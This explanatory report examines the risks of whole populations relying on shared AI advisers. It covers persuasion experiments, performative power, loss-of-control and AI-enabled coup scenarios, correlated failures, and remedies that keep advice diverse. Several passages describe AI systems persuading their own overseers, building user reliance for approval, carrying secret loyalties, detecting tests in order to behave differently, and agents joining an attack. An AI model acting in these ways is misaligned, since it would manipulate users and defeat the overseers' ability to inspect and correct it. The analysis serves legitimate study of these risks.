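Studies of real users give a little support to some of the assumptions. In the five-day trial by Google DeepMind, people's willingness to take a chatbot's advice rose slightly with each session. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they risked handing over their judgement. But neither finding shows that a company's training has led a chatbot to build reliance in the way Oberman describes.

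### Power over a whole population

A small influence on each person matters more when one party has it over a great many people. A persuasive friend might sway half the decisions of three people. If 500 million users each made one decision with the help of an AI adviser, and its operator could change one in a thousand of those decisions, the operator would change 500,000. Friends also push in different directions, so their effects on a country largely cancel out, while an operator can push everyone the same way.

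Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. The name comes from "performative" predictions, which change the thing they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, uses traffic forecasts as an example, because drivers choose their routes partly on the basis of the forecast. Performative power is how far a firm can change what people do by changing its algorithm:

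P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z(u, f))]

The sum covers all n people. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z(u, f) is what they would do if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. The supremum, written "sup", gives the largest change in people's behaviour that any action by the firm could cause.

In the earlier example of a million people unsure about changing jobs, 300,000 followed an adviser that leaned towards leaving. If the operator reversed the lean and the same people followed it, all 300,000 would stay instead. If each changed decision counts as a distance of 1, the operator's performative power is at least 0.3, although its actual advice changed only 15% of decisions. Performative power measures how much the operator could change people's decisions, including by steering them in opposite directions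 so that the totals stay the same.

The effect of any action the firm can take is a lower bound on its power, so investigators don't need to find its most powerful action. In the Korean pension experiment, switching from the conservative portfolio to the aggressive one moved 13.7% of participants' money into high-risk products. A provider that could make the same switch for similar savers would have at least that much power over this part of their pensions.

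### A measurement on web search

The main real-world measurement concerns search engines. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before people saw them. More than 80 volunteers used it for their everyday searches over five months, producing about 57,000 queries.

On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Clicks fell by 66% when the extension combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes. The effect of ranking was larger on Bing, though there was less data. The volunteers could still see the result they would otherwise have clicked, slightly further down the page.

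Clicks are minor decisions, so the study doesn't show that a search engine can change anyone's career or vote. A chatbot might have more influence than a search engine because it often gives one answer and leaves out the alternatives, or less because people can question the answer and ask for others. Finding out would take a similar experiment on chatbots.

### Experiments on deliberate persuasion

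Search engines influence people through the order of results, but a chatbot can also argue with its users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

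The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
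|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

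Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. Users therefore might not notice if an operator misled them, and they might not resist its arguments even if it was honest.

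In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. In the earlier experiment, ChatGPT's advice had no clear effect on donations. The sums and models differed, but so did the instructions, because Claude was told to raise money. If the instructions explain much of the difference, a chatbot that has little effect on people's decisions today could have a large one after its operator rewrites a few lines of its instructions.

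When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The team could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new donation. So a single conversation gives an operator little lasting power over people's views. A conversation shortly before a vote could still matter, and someone who uses the same chatbot every week could hear the same argument many times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

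The participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about government policy. But people who ask a chatbot for advice start the conversation themselves and may be more receptive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that chatbots can shift political views even without instructions to persuade.

### Who would hold the power

The operator is the most obvious candidate to hold this power, because it trains the system and writes its standing instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The faulty GPT-4o update showed how quickly an operator can change the advice everyone receives, though that change was an accident.

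A government could gain the same influence by giving orders to the operator. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 removed an adviser but didn't slant its advice, and Anthropic announced it. A secret order to favour one side of a political question would be harder to detect. A government with authority over several operators could also give them all the same order, so users couldn't avoid the bias by switching between those operators.

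An insider needs only access to the system's instructions to change what it tells users, as the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt showed. To gain lasting influence, an insider would have to make a subtler change and hide it from colleagues as well as users.

The hardest case to assess is whether the system itself gains power. In Oberman's model, an adviser gains influence because its training rewards approval, though nobody has decided that it should. But this adviser has no plan for what people should do with their lives, so it doesn't yet have power in the sense of getting its way. For that, it would need goals of its own and a tendency to use its influence to pursue them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that such a system could persuade the people whose job is to check it. Their experiments show that current models have some of the necessary skill, but not that any model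 has such goals.

Influence can also pass from one holder to another. An operator might spend years earning people's trust with honest advice, and then be sold, receive a government order or hire a dishonest engineer. Whoever controlled the system next would inherit that trust. An operator's good record therefore gives only limited reassurance about how its influence will be used later.

### What could limit that power

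Competition is the most common reply, and Hardt and colleagues support it with a proof. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can both end up with zero performative power, because any firm that makes unwelcome demands loses everyone to its rival. Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, claims that AI "necessarily centralises power" if all decisions pass through it. The proof suggests that power need not centralise if people can choose between independent systems.

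The proof assumes that people can tell which firm serves them better. It concerns people who adapt to a firm's rules to be accepted, such as video makers who want a platform to recommend their work. They find out whether they succeeded, but someone who gets slanted career advice may never learn that it was slanted. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were bad at spotting false claims. Competition also helps less when one firm dominates. If users divided evenly among ten similar operators, each would have about a tenth of a monopoly's power, but ChatGPT still has most of the market. Firms that collude can also recover the power of a monopoly, according to Hardt and colleagues.

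Competition could also spread power among the people who use AI to persuade. If persuasive AI is cheap, small charities and local campaigners could use it against richer opponents, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. But everyone using it would still depend on its suppliers.

People can limit an operator's power by switching, even if only one AI company exists, because they can go back to a doctor, a friend or a search engine. Hardt and colleagues prove in their model that a firm's power can't exceed a fixed multiple of its advantage over the next best option, so a firm has no power if the alternative is just as good. ChatGPT's falling share of browser visits suggests that people do switch, but it doesn't suggest that they leave because of slanted advice. Switching gets harder the longer someone relies on a chatbot that knows their history, or as they lose the skill of managing without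 it.

The best evidence that public scrutiny can work comes from cases involving Google's search engine. In 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The browser experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues shows that outsiders can measure a platform's influence without its help. But the court case took years, and search rankings are easier to check than chatbot replies, which are private and differ from user to user. Scrutiny is therefore most likely to catch crude or long-lasting bias.

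People might also learn to distrust AI that tries to persuade them, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found no sign that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Their own experiments can't settle the question, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Such a label also doesn't show who instructed the AI or what they wanted, and this information might make people most wary. A better test would show half the participants the AI's instructions before the conversation.

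## From shared advice to loss of human control

Nobody has yet seen people lose control of a country or an economy because they shared an AI adviser. The claim that this could happen rests on arguments and imagined scenarios, which are weaker evidence than usage records, audits or experiments. Those stronger kinds of evidence can still test individual steps of the argument, such as whether people lose skills when they rely on AI.

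### What it means to lose control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. To do this, a system would need the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

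Bengio and colleagues set aside "passive" loss of control in a footnote. This happens when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. Shared advice leads mainly towards this kind. Bengio and colleagues also report that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others find it implausible. That dispute is mostly about systems that resist, so we can learn little from it about advisers.

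Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome must also depend on what the person does, so nobody controls the sunrise, and a lottery winner didn't control the win. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any.

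A city that wants less traffic, for example, must be able to drop or change that goal if it turns out to be a mistake. It needs a working feedback loop of traffic counts, decisions and action. Its departments have to work toward roughly the same goal. It also needs enough possible responses to cope with whatever problems come up, which Chin and colleagues, following the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, call requisite variety.

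Requisite variety is a capacity to respond, and it doesn't require people to differ from each other. A heating system lacks it if it can't warm a room in a blizzard. But Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and shared advice could narrow the range of things it will do. A country might have hundreds of economists who could each suggest a different response to a bank run. If they all ask one AI and pass on its top recommendation, the country could still respond in many ways but will only try one. An adviser could also widen the range if it suggested responses that none of the economists had thought of.

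Chin and colleagues define loss of control much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. Their definition includes a broken thermostat, and they accept that many such losses do no harm and end when someone fixes the fault. Bengio and colleagues exclude anything people can easily repair. The worry about shared advice falls between the two definitions. It is that people could lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes, even if those systems never resist.

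### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control through many small transfers of decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed them. A government that lives on taxes from workers has to keep those workers reasonably healthy and content, and a government that needs soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. If AI does the work and staffs government offices, the government has less reason to listen to people. They can still strike, but a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labour. Each replacement may save money or improve a service, so there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

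This could happen even with thousands of unrelated AI systems, but shared advice may also keep people from noticing or opposing the change. A voter, a journalist and an opposition politician who suspect that the government has stopped listening to the public might all ask the same chatbot whether their suspicion is reasonable. If the chatbot judges each transfer of control on its own, it may well find each one sensible, and all three people may decide not to object.

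Shared advice could also restore some influence to people who can't afford a lawyer or a lobbyist, because they could use a competent chatbot to challenge a decision.

### Correlated automation failure

In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a faster route, which he called a correlated automation failure. In his scenario, society has automated a great deal, and the systems behave well in ordinary conditions, though some do so only because it wins them influence. Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, exposes a few systems to conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail in turn, and the systems that were cooperating to gain influence no longer have a reason to cooperate. By then people depend on automation too heavily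 to manage without it.

The failures in this scenario spread from system to system. If the systems all ran on one model, a single unfamiliar event could cause the same failure in all of them without it having to spread. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a delivery company. If one driver loses control of a truck, the company can send a replacement truck to deliver the goods, but if an earthquake stops most of the drivers, it can't deliver on time.

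Shared advice would also affect the people who have to respond to the shock. During a bank run, ministers, bank managers and savers might all ask the same system what to do, just when its training is least likely to help. But advice takes effect more slowly than automation, because people have to read it and act on it, and some won't. That delay gives others a chance to notice that something is wrong.

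### AI-enabled seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered how a few people could use AI to take control of a country. People who seize power illegally have normally needed help from many soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs would remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions later use. A small group might also get exclusive access to the most capable systems.

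Secret loyalties become more dangerous when institutions share an AI system, because one act of tampering could affect an army, a court and a newspaper at once. Shared advice could also weaken resistance from people who still have their jobs. A colonel who receives a dubious order might ask a chatbot whether it is lawful. If every colonel gets the same reassuring answer, each may also expect the others to obey, which makes refusing riskier.

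Influence over advice could help plotters during a coup, but they would still need to control things like weapons, money or communications to seize power. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of one persuasive conversation mostly fades within months, and a coup may be over in days, before the effect has faded.

### The argument in five premises

These scenarios differ in who or what ends up in charge, but the case against shared advice can be put as one argument:

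1. Most people and institutions rely on one AI system, or on several that answer alike, for important decisions.
2. The system has a fault or slant that affects many of its users at the same time.
3. People who rely on the system lose the ability or the habit of judging without it.
4. The people whose job is to catch mistakes, such as regulators, auditors and journalists, use the same adviser and miss what it misses.
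5. The harm grows faster than people can repair it.

If all five premises are true, people can no longer correct or stop a system that shapes important outcomes. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 33%. These numbers are only illustrations of how doubts about individual premises can add up. Some dangers don't require all five premises. A group that used a shared adviser to seize power quickly could succeed even if people's judgement had never declined.

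**Wide reliance.** Usage records show that people consult the same few systems, and businesses also rely on a few providers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs, which let a company's own software call a model. It is much less clear that people rely on these systems for important decisions, because nobody has shown that they widely act on the advice without checking it. So the premise is only partly established, though it could become more accurate as use grows.

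The premise that AI advisers have faults in common has the best support. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models often choose the same wrong answer, and OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within about a day. Copies of a model can also go wrong together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack in July 2026, though those agents could message each other and separate users' chatbots can't. The known chatbot faults were short-lived. A fault would probably have to last much longer for people to lose control, and nobody knows how many such faults have gone unnoticed.

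**Decay of independent judgement.** Chin and colleagues report three randomised trials in which people did maths or reading problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, these people solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Some of this large gap may come from the disruption of suddenly losing the assistant, and the result doesn't show how long the gap lasts.

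A clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite comes closer to the premise, because it involved people who already had the skill. After three months of AI support, doctors' rate of detecting tumours without AI had fallen by about 6 percentage points, though other changes at the clinics over that time could explain the drop. Bengio and colleagues also mention a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who already think less critically may use AI more.

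Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues point out that matches have made people better at lighting fires. Judgement differs in that people need it most when the adviser is wrong, but not everybody has to keep it. Most drivers could forget how to read a map without much danger, as long as enough people could still tell when the navigation app was wrong.

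The people who are supposed to correct an adviser's mistakes may rely on that adviser themselves, as happened with mortgage ratings before 2008. Regulators used the ratings in their own rules, so a mistake in the ratings also weakened regulation.

Experiments suggest that AI can make people worse at checking. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. People were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools helped people spot misinformation in the short term, but after prolonged use people spotted less of it without the tools. A newsroom that adopted such a tool could improve its checking for years and still be less prepared to catch the tool's mistakes.

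But it takes very few independent reviewers to catch a mistake. If ten reviewers independently examine a decision based on bad advice, and each has an 80% chance of spotting the problem, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If nine of them instead rely on the adviser and never spot the problem, the chance is still only 20%. The premise therefore requires nearly all correctors to share the adviser's blind spot.

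A reviewer who spots a problem also has to convince the others, and a lone objection may be easier to dismiss when more people agree with the adviser. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, it gave users' approval more weight than some expert testers' doubts.

The weakest premise is that harm would happen faster than people could repair it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The mortgage ratings misled investors for years and contributed to a global financial crisis, but governments could still respond and change the rules. None of the recorded failures of a shared adviser or system left people permanently unable to correct it.

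This record is less reassuring than it looks because the repairs depended on people who could still judge for themselves. If the third and fourth premises became true, similar failures could last much longer. Surviving small failures may also be little evidence that we would survive larger ones. Chin and colleagues note that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five.

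The premise is most plausible for gradual disempowerment, where speed matters less. People may see no damage that would prompt them to fix the problem, and by the time they want it fixed, they may have lost the influence to demand it. The premise is least plausible for ordinary advice about what to eat or study. Such advice can seriously harm individuals, but they can still change their adviser.

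### What AI risk experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

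The experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they adopt pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

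The average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from concentration of power was 18% without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with them. When Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to name three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% included concentration of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often, at 26.8%.

Loss of human agency ranked lower, outside the five most severe risks. This category covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control. With safeguards, every risk on the list had a more than 5% chance of catastrophic harm. Five stayed above 10%, but loss of human agency wasn't one of them, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. A related category, overreliance and unsafe use, came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for severity, possibly because overreliance worries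 people in ways the severity scale doesn't measure.

The 18% isn't an estimate of how likely people are to lose control, because a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if the world recovered within a year, and the category also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. None of the 24 categories was specifically about many people sharing one adviser. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

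The study is probably more useful for comparing risks than for judging how likely any of them is. Its ranking suggests that experts worry more about who controls AI than about people handing decisions to it. Even this comparison is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it is easier to picture a catastrophe resulting from a sudden attack than from slow social change, which could have lowered the rating for loss of agency.

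### The case for one well-inspected system

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine what would have to go wrong for AI to cause human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. They accept that failures may coincide when essential institutions depend on shared models, but argue that this doesn't show that a permanent catastrophe would follow. In a typical sequence, a hazard would have to cause serious effects and spread widely, and people would have to fail first to stop it and then to recover. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

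Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same standard to delegation. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to take them back, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if all the realistic ways to reverse it disappear. This is a sound objection to inferring the end of human control directly from ChatGPT's market share. But it doesn't show that the later steps are unlikely, and they don't estimate the probability of those steps.

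Concentration could even make people safer, because one system is easier to inspect than many. Suppose a country can carry out 100 inspections a year, and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular serious fault. If everyone uses one system, it gets all 100 inspections, and the chance of missing the fault is about 0.6%. If people use 50 systems, each with its own serious fault, each system gets two inspections, and the chance of missing its fault is about 90%. On average, about 90% of people would be using a system with an undetected fault. Hedden and Raghavan's point about finding discrimination in a single ranking fits this argument.

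The calculation assumes that every inspection gives a fresh chance of finding the fault. If one fault in ten is of a kind that the inspectors' methods can't detect, the chance that the single system keeps its fault rises from 0.6% to a little over 10%, and further inspections hardly reduce it. The single system would still expose fewer people on average than the 50 systems. But its failure would affect everybody, which matters if a society can survive many scattered mistakes but not one that everybody makes.

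So the advantage depends first on the kind of fault. Inspectors can check whether a chatbot gives the right drug doses. They would find it much harder to detect a faint political slant, or an adviser that makes users slightly more reliant with each conversation. Testing has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a system could pass repeated inspections of the same kind and still behave differently afterwards.

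The inspectors also need to be independent of the adviser and its operator. If they use the adviser to plan their tests and interpret the results, 100 inspections may reveal little more than one. They need enough authority to get faults corrected, since a company that profits from a fault may prefer to dispute it.

Even a quick correction helps only if people can manage without the system until it is fixed. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, most users could fall back on its older models. A country with only one adviser might have to choose between using a system it knows is faulty and doing without advice that its hospitals and ministries depend on. Officials might then keep the faulty system running.

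A single well-inspected system therefore protects best against accidents that inspectors can recognise and its operator is willing to fix. It protects much less against gradual disempowerment, because it can pass every technical test while people lose influence over the institutions that use it. It could make a deliberate seizure of power easier, because anyone who gained control of the operator and its inspectors could change everyone's advice through the updates normally used to correct it.

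## Measures to keep advice diverse and failures separate

People can consult several AI advisers instead of relying on one, operators can vary how a single system answers, and governments can regulate the companies that supply AI. No single measure is enough. A second chatbot helps when the first breaks down, but it may make the same mistakes. A chatbot that varies its answers can make people's choices less alike, but its operator keeps just as much influence.

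### What a second adviser adds

Suppose an adviser gets 1% of questions badly wrong. If a second adviser is just as good and its failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of questions, or one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each adviser's failures have a common cause, such as the same mistaken article in their training data, that cause makes both fail on 0.1% of questions. Their other failures, on 0.9% of questions each, are independent and coincide on about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or eleven times the figure for fully independent advisers.

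If each of n advisers fails with probability p, and a share b of the failures has a common cause that affects them all, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

bp + [(1 − b)p]ⁿ

Extra advisers shrink only the second term. The table uses a failure rate of 1%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two advisers fail | All of three advisers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
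| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause, a third adviser hardly helps, but a second is still well worth having because it correctly answers about 89% of the questions the first gets wrong. Someone who gets two conflicting answers must still work out which is right, but they know there is a problem.

### Programs that failed together

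Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams to do the same job would fail independently. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the failures were independent. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases.

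Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

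The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Faults like this appeared at both universities, so using programmers from different institutions didn't guarantee that their errors would differ. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and warned that they had tested only one small program.

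Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of the 48 programs that passed the trial cases, at least two failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake in geometry. Taking a vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

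A single very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, which makes that improvement less impressive. Two sound programs can easily outvote a bad one, but voting does little to correct a mistake that most of the programs share. Each of the worst 5% of single programs failed on at least 429 cases, and each of the worst 5% of trios failed on at least 419.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the style of the request made little difference,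 so someone who rewords a question to the same chatbot probably shouldn't count the reply as a second opinion.

On programming problems with definite answers, no combination of models did better than the best single one. A user who knows which adviser is the most accurate may therefore do best to rely on it alone. If everyone does this, they all end up with the same adviser, much like the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. The result may not apply to questions such as career advice, where people rarely know which chatbot is best.

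### When several AI advisers agree

Organisations increasingly use several AI agents to check each other's work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that agents built on the same model can all miss the same error, and the checking will then look successful to a supervisor. It recommends treating unanimity on unfamiliar or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign, and adding human reviewers or checks based on fixed rules. Its main evidence is Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors.

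People may also find unanimous advice hard to resist. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions about either whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each, they made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction.

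The advisers were decision trees rather than chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A language model wrote explanations for the trees' predictions. Each tree was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while participants were right on about 64% before they saw any advice.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

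The results for incomes show how strongly people responded to agreement among three advisers.

| Participant's first answer | Panel's majority | Changed their answer when all three agreed | Changed their answer when the panel split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 90% | 46% |
| Right | Wrong | 79% | 40% |

People were therefore almost as likely to follow a unanimous panel when it was wrong as when it was right. They were more independent on the other two tasks, but agreement had a similar effect. Following the panel still helped on average, because unanimous panels were usually right.

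When one of five advisers disagreed with the rest, people were less likely to adopt the majority's answer about reoffending or dating, but their accuracy still rose after the advice. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate. A service that consults several chatbots could therefore show one well-argued dissenting answer, if there is one, instead of every reply. Inventing a dissenter would be a mistake, because it would also make people less likely to follow good advice.

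Each group had only about 30 people, and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't measure whether people's choices became more alike. The experiment may also understate the danger with real chatbots. If ten chatbots have learned the same mistake, a user who consults them all could become more confident in it than a user who asked only one.

### Changing how one system answers

An operator can also create variety within one system by randomising its answers. Suppose a chatbot advises a million people on two savings plans, and there is a 60% chance that plan A will turn out better for all of them. If it recommends A to everyone, there is a 40% chance that all million get the worse plan. If it recommends A to a random 60% of people and B to the rest, at most 600,000 get the worse plan. But the average share who get the better plan falls from 60% to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

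The 400,000 people who hear about plan B get worse advice so that everyone else is safer. They could reasonably object, especially if nobody told them this. Randomising makes nobody worse off when two options are equally good, so it suits close decisions but not drug doses. Where the problem is crowding, giving the system information may work better than randomising. In the simulated haulage market, showing the AI systems the remaining capacity spread out the loads and made the firms better off.

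Some evidence suggests that randomising can work without reducing accuracy. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models to write several answers, with a probability for each, instead of just one. On creative writing tasks this made the replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and the team found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. They did not measure whether people's decisions also became more varied.

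Showing people several options leaves the decision to them, and they usually know more about their own lives than the chatbot does. But it adds little variety if everyone picks the first option. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that position strongly affects clicks on search results, so it would make sense to shuffle options that are about equally good, although this can't help with an option that the chatbot never lists.

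Developers can also try to train models on a wider range of values. If the replies that people rate during training all express similar values, developers learn little from the ratings about how people differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. When the team generated deliberately contrasting replies, training methods got better at learning people's different preferences. This shows that a model can learn more varied preferences, but not that its users will then make more varied choices.

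Another approach is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Timing Matters* (2025), a writing experiment with 60 participants, Qin and colleagues found that people who used a language model from the beginning produced fewer original ideas than those who thought alone first. But answering first does little to protect people against persuasive advice. The participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment and the Korean savers all answered first, and the savers' portfolios still moved substantially towards the AI's recommendation.

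People may also get more varied advice if they can explain their needs with less effort. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI from AI* describes a mathematical model by Castro, Gao and Martin in which users weigh the effort of refining a request against how well the reply fits them. People with common tastes accept the first reply, while those with the most unusual tastes avoid AI. In the model, tools that make it easier to communicate with the AI reduce homogenisation, but the review describes no test of this prediction.

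### The trouble with personalisation

A chatbot can save users effort by remembering details about them. This can keep different people's choices distinct, although Matz and colleagues found that it tended to narrow the range of each person's choices. It can also deepen reliance, because once a chatbot has stored ten years of someone's jobs, debts and family arguments, it is hard for them to switch to a rival that has none of that information.

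Personalisation could therefore make choices more varied while giving the operator more power. Regularly resetting the adviser's memory would weaken the incentive to build reliance, as in Oberman's model, but would also erase the information that made the advice fit. A better compromise might be to let people keep the record themselves and take it to any adviser. That would make it easier to switch advisers, but it wouldn't help people recognise when they should.

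### Rules for suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating a shared technology supplier as a danger in itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets them supervise technology companies that many financial firms depend on. To identify these companies, they began with the registers that firms must keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They named 19 in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators and telecoms companies.

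None of the 19 is a specialist AI developer. However, officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers were likely to come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

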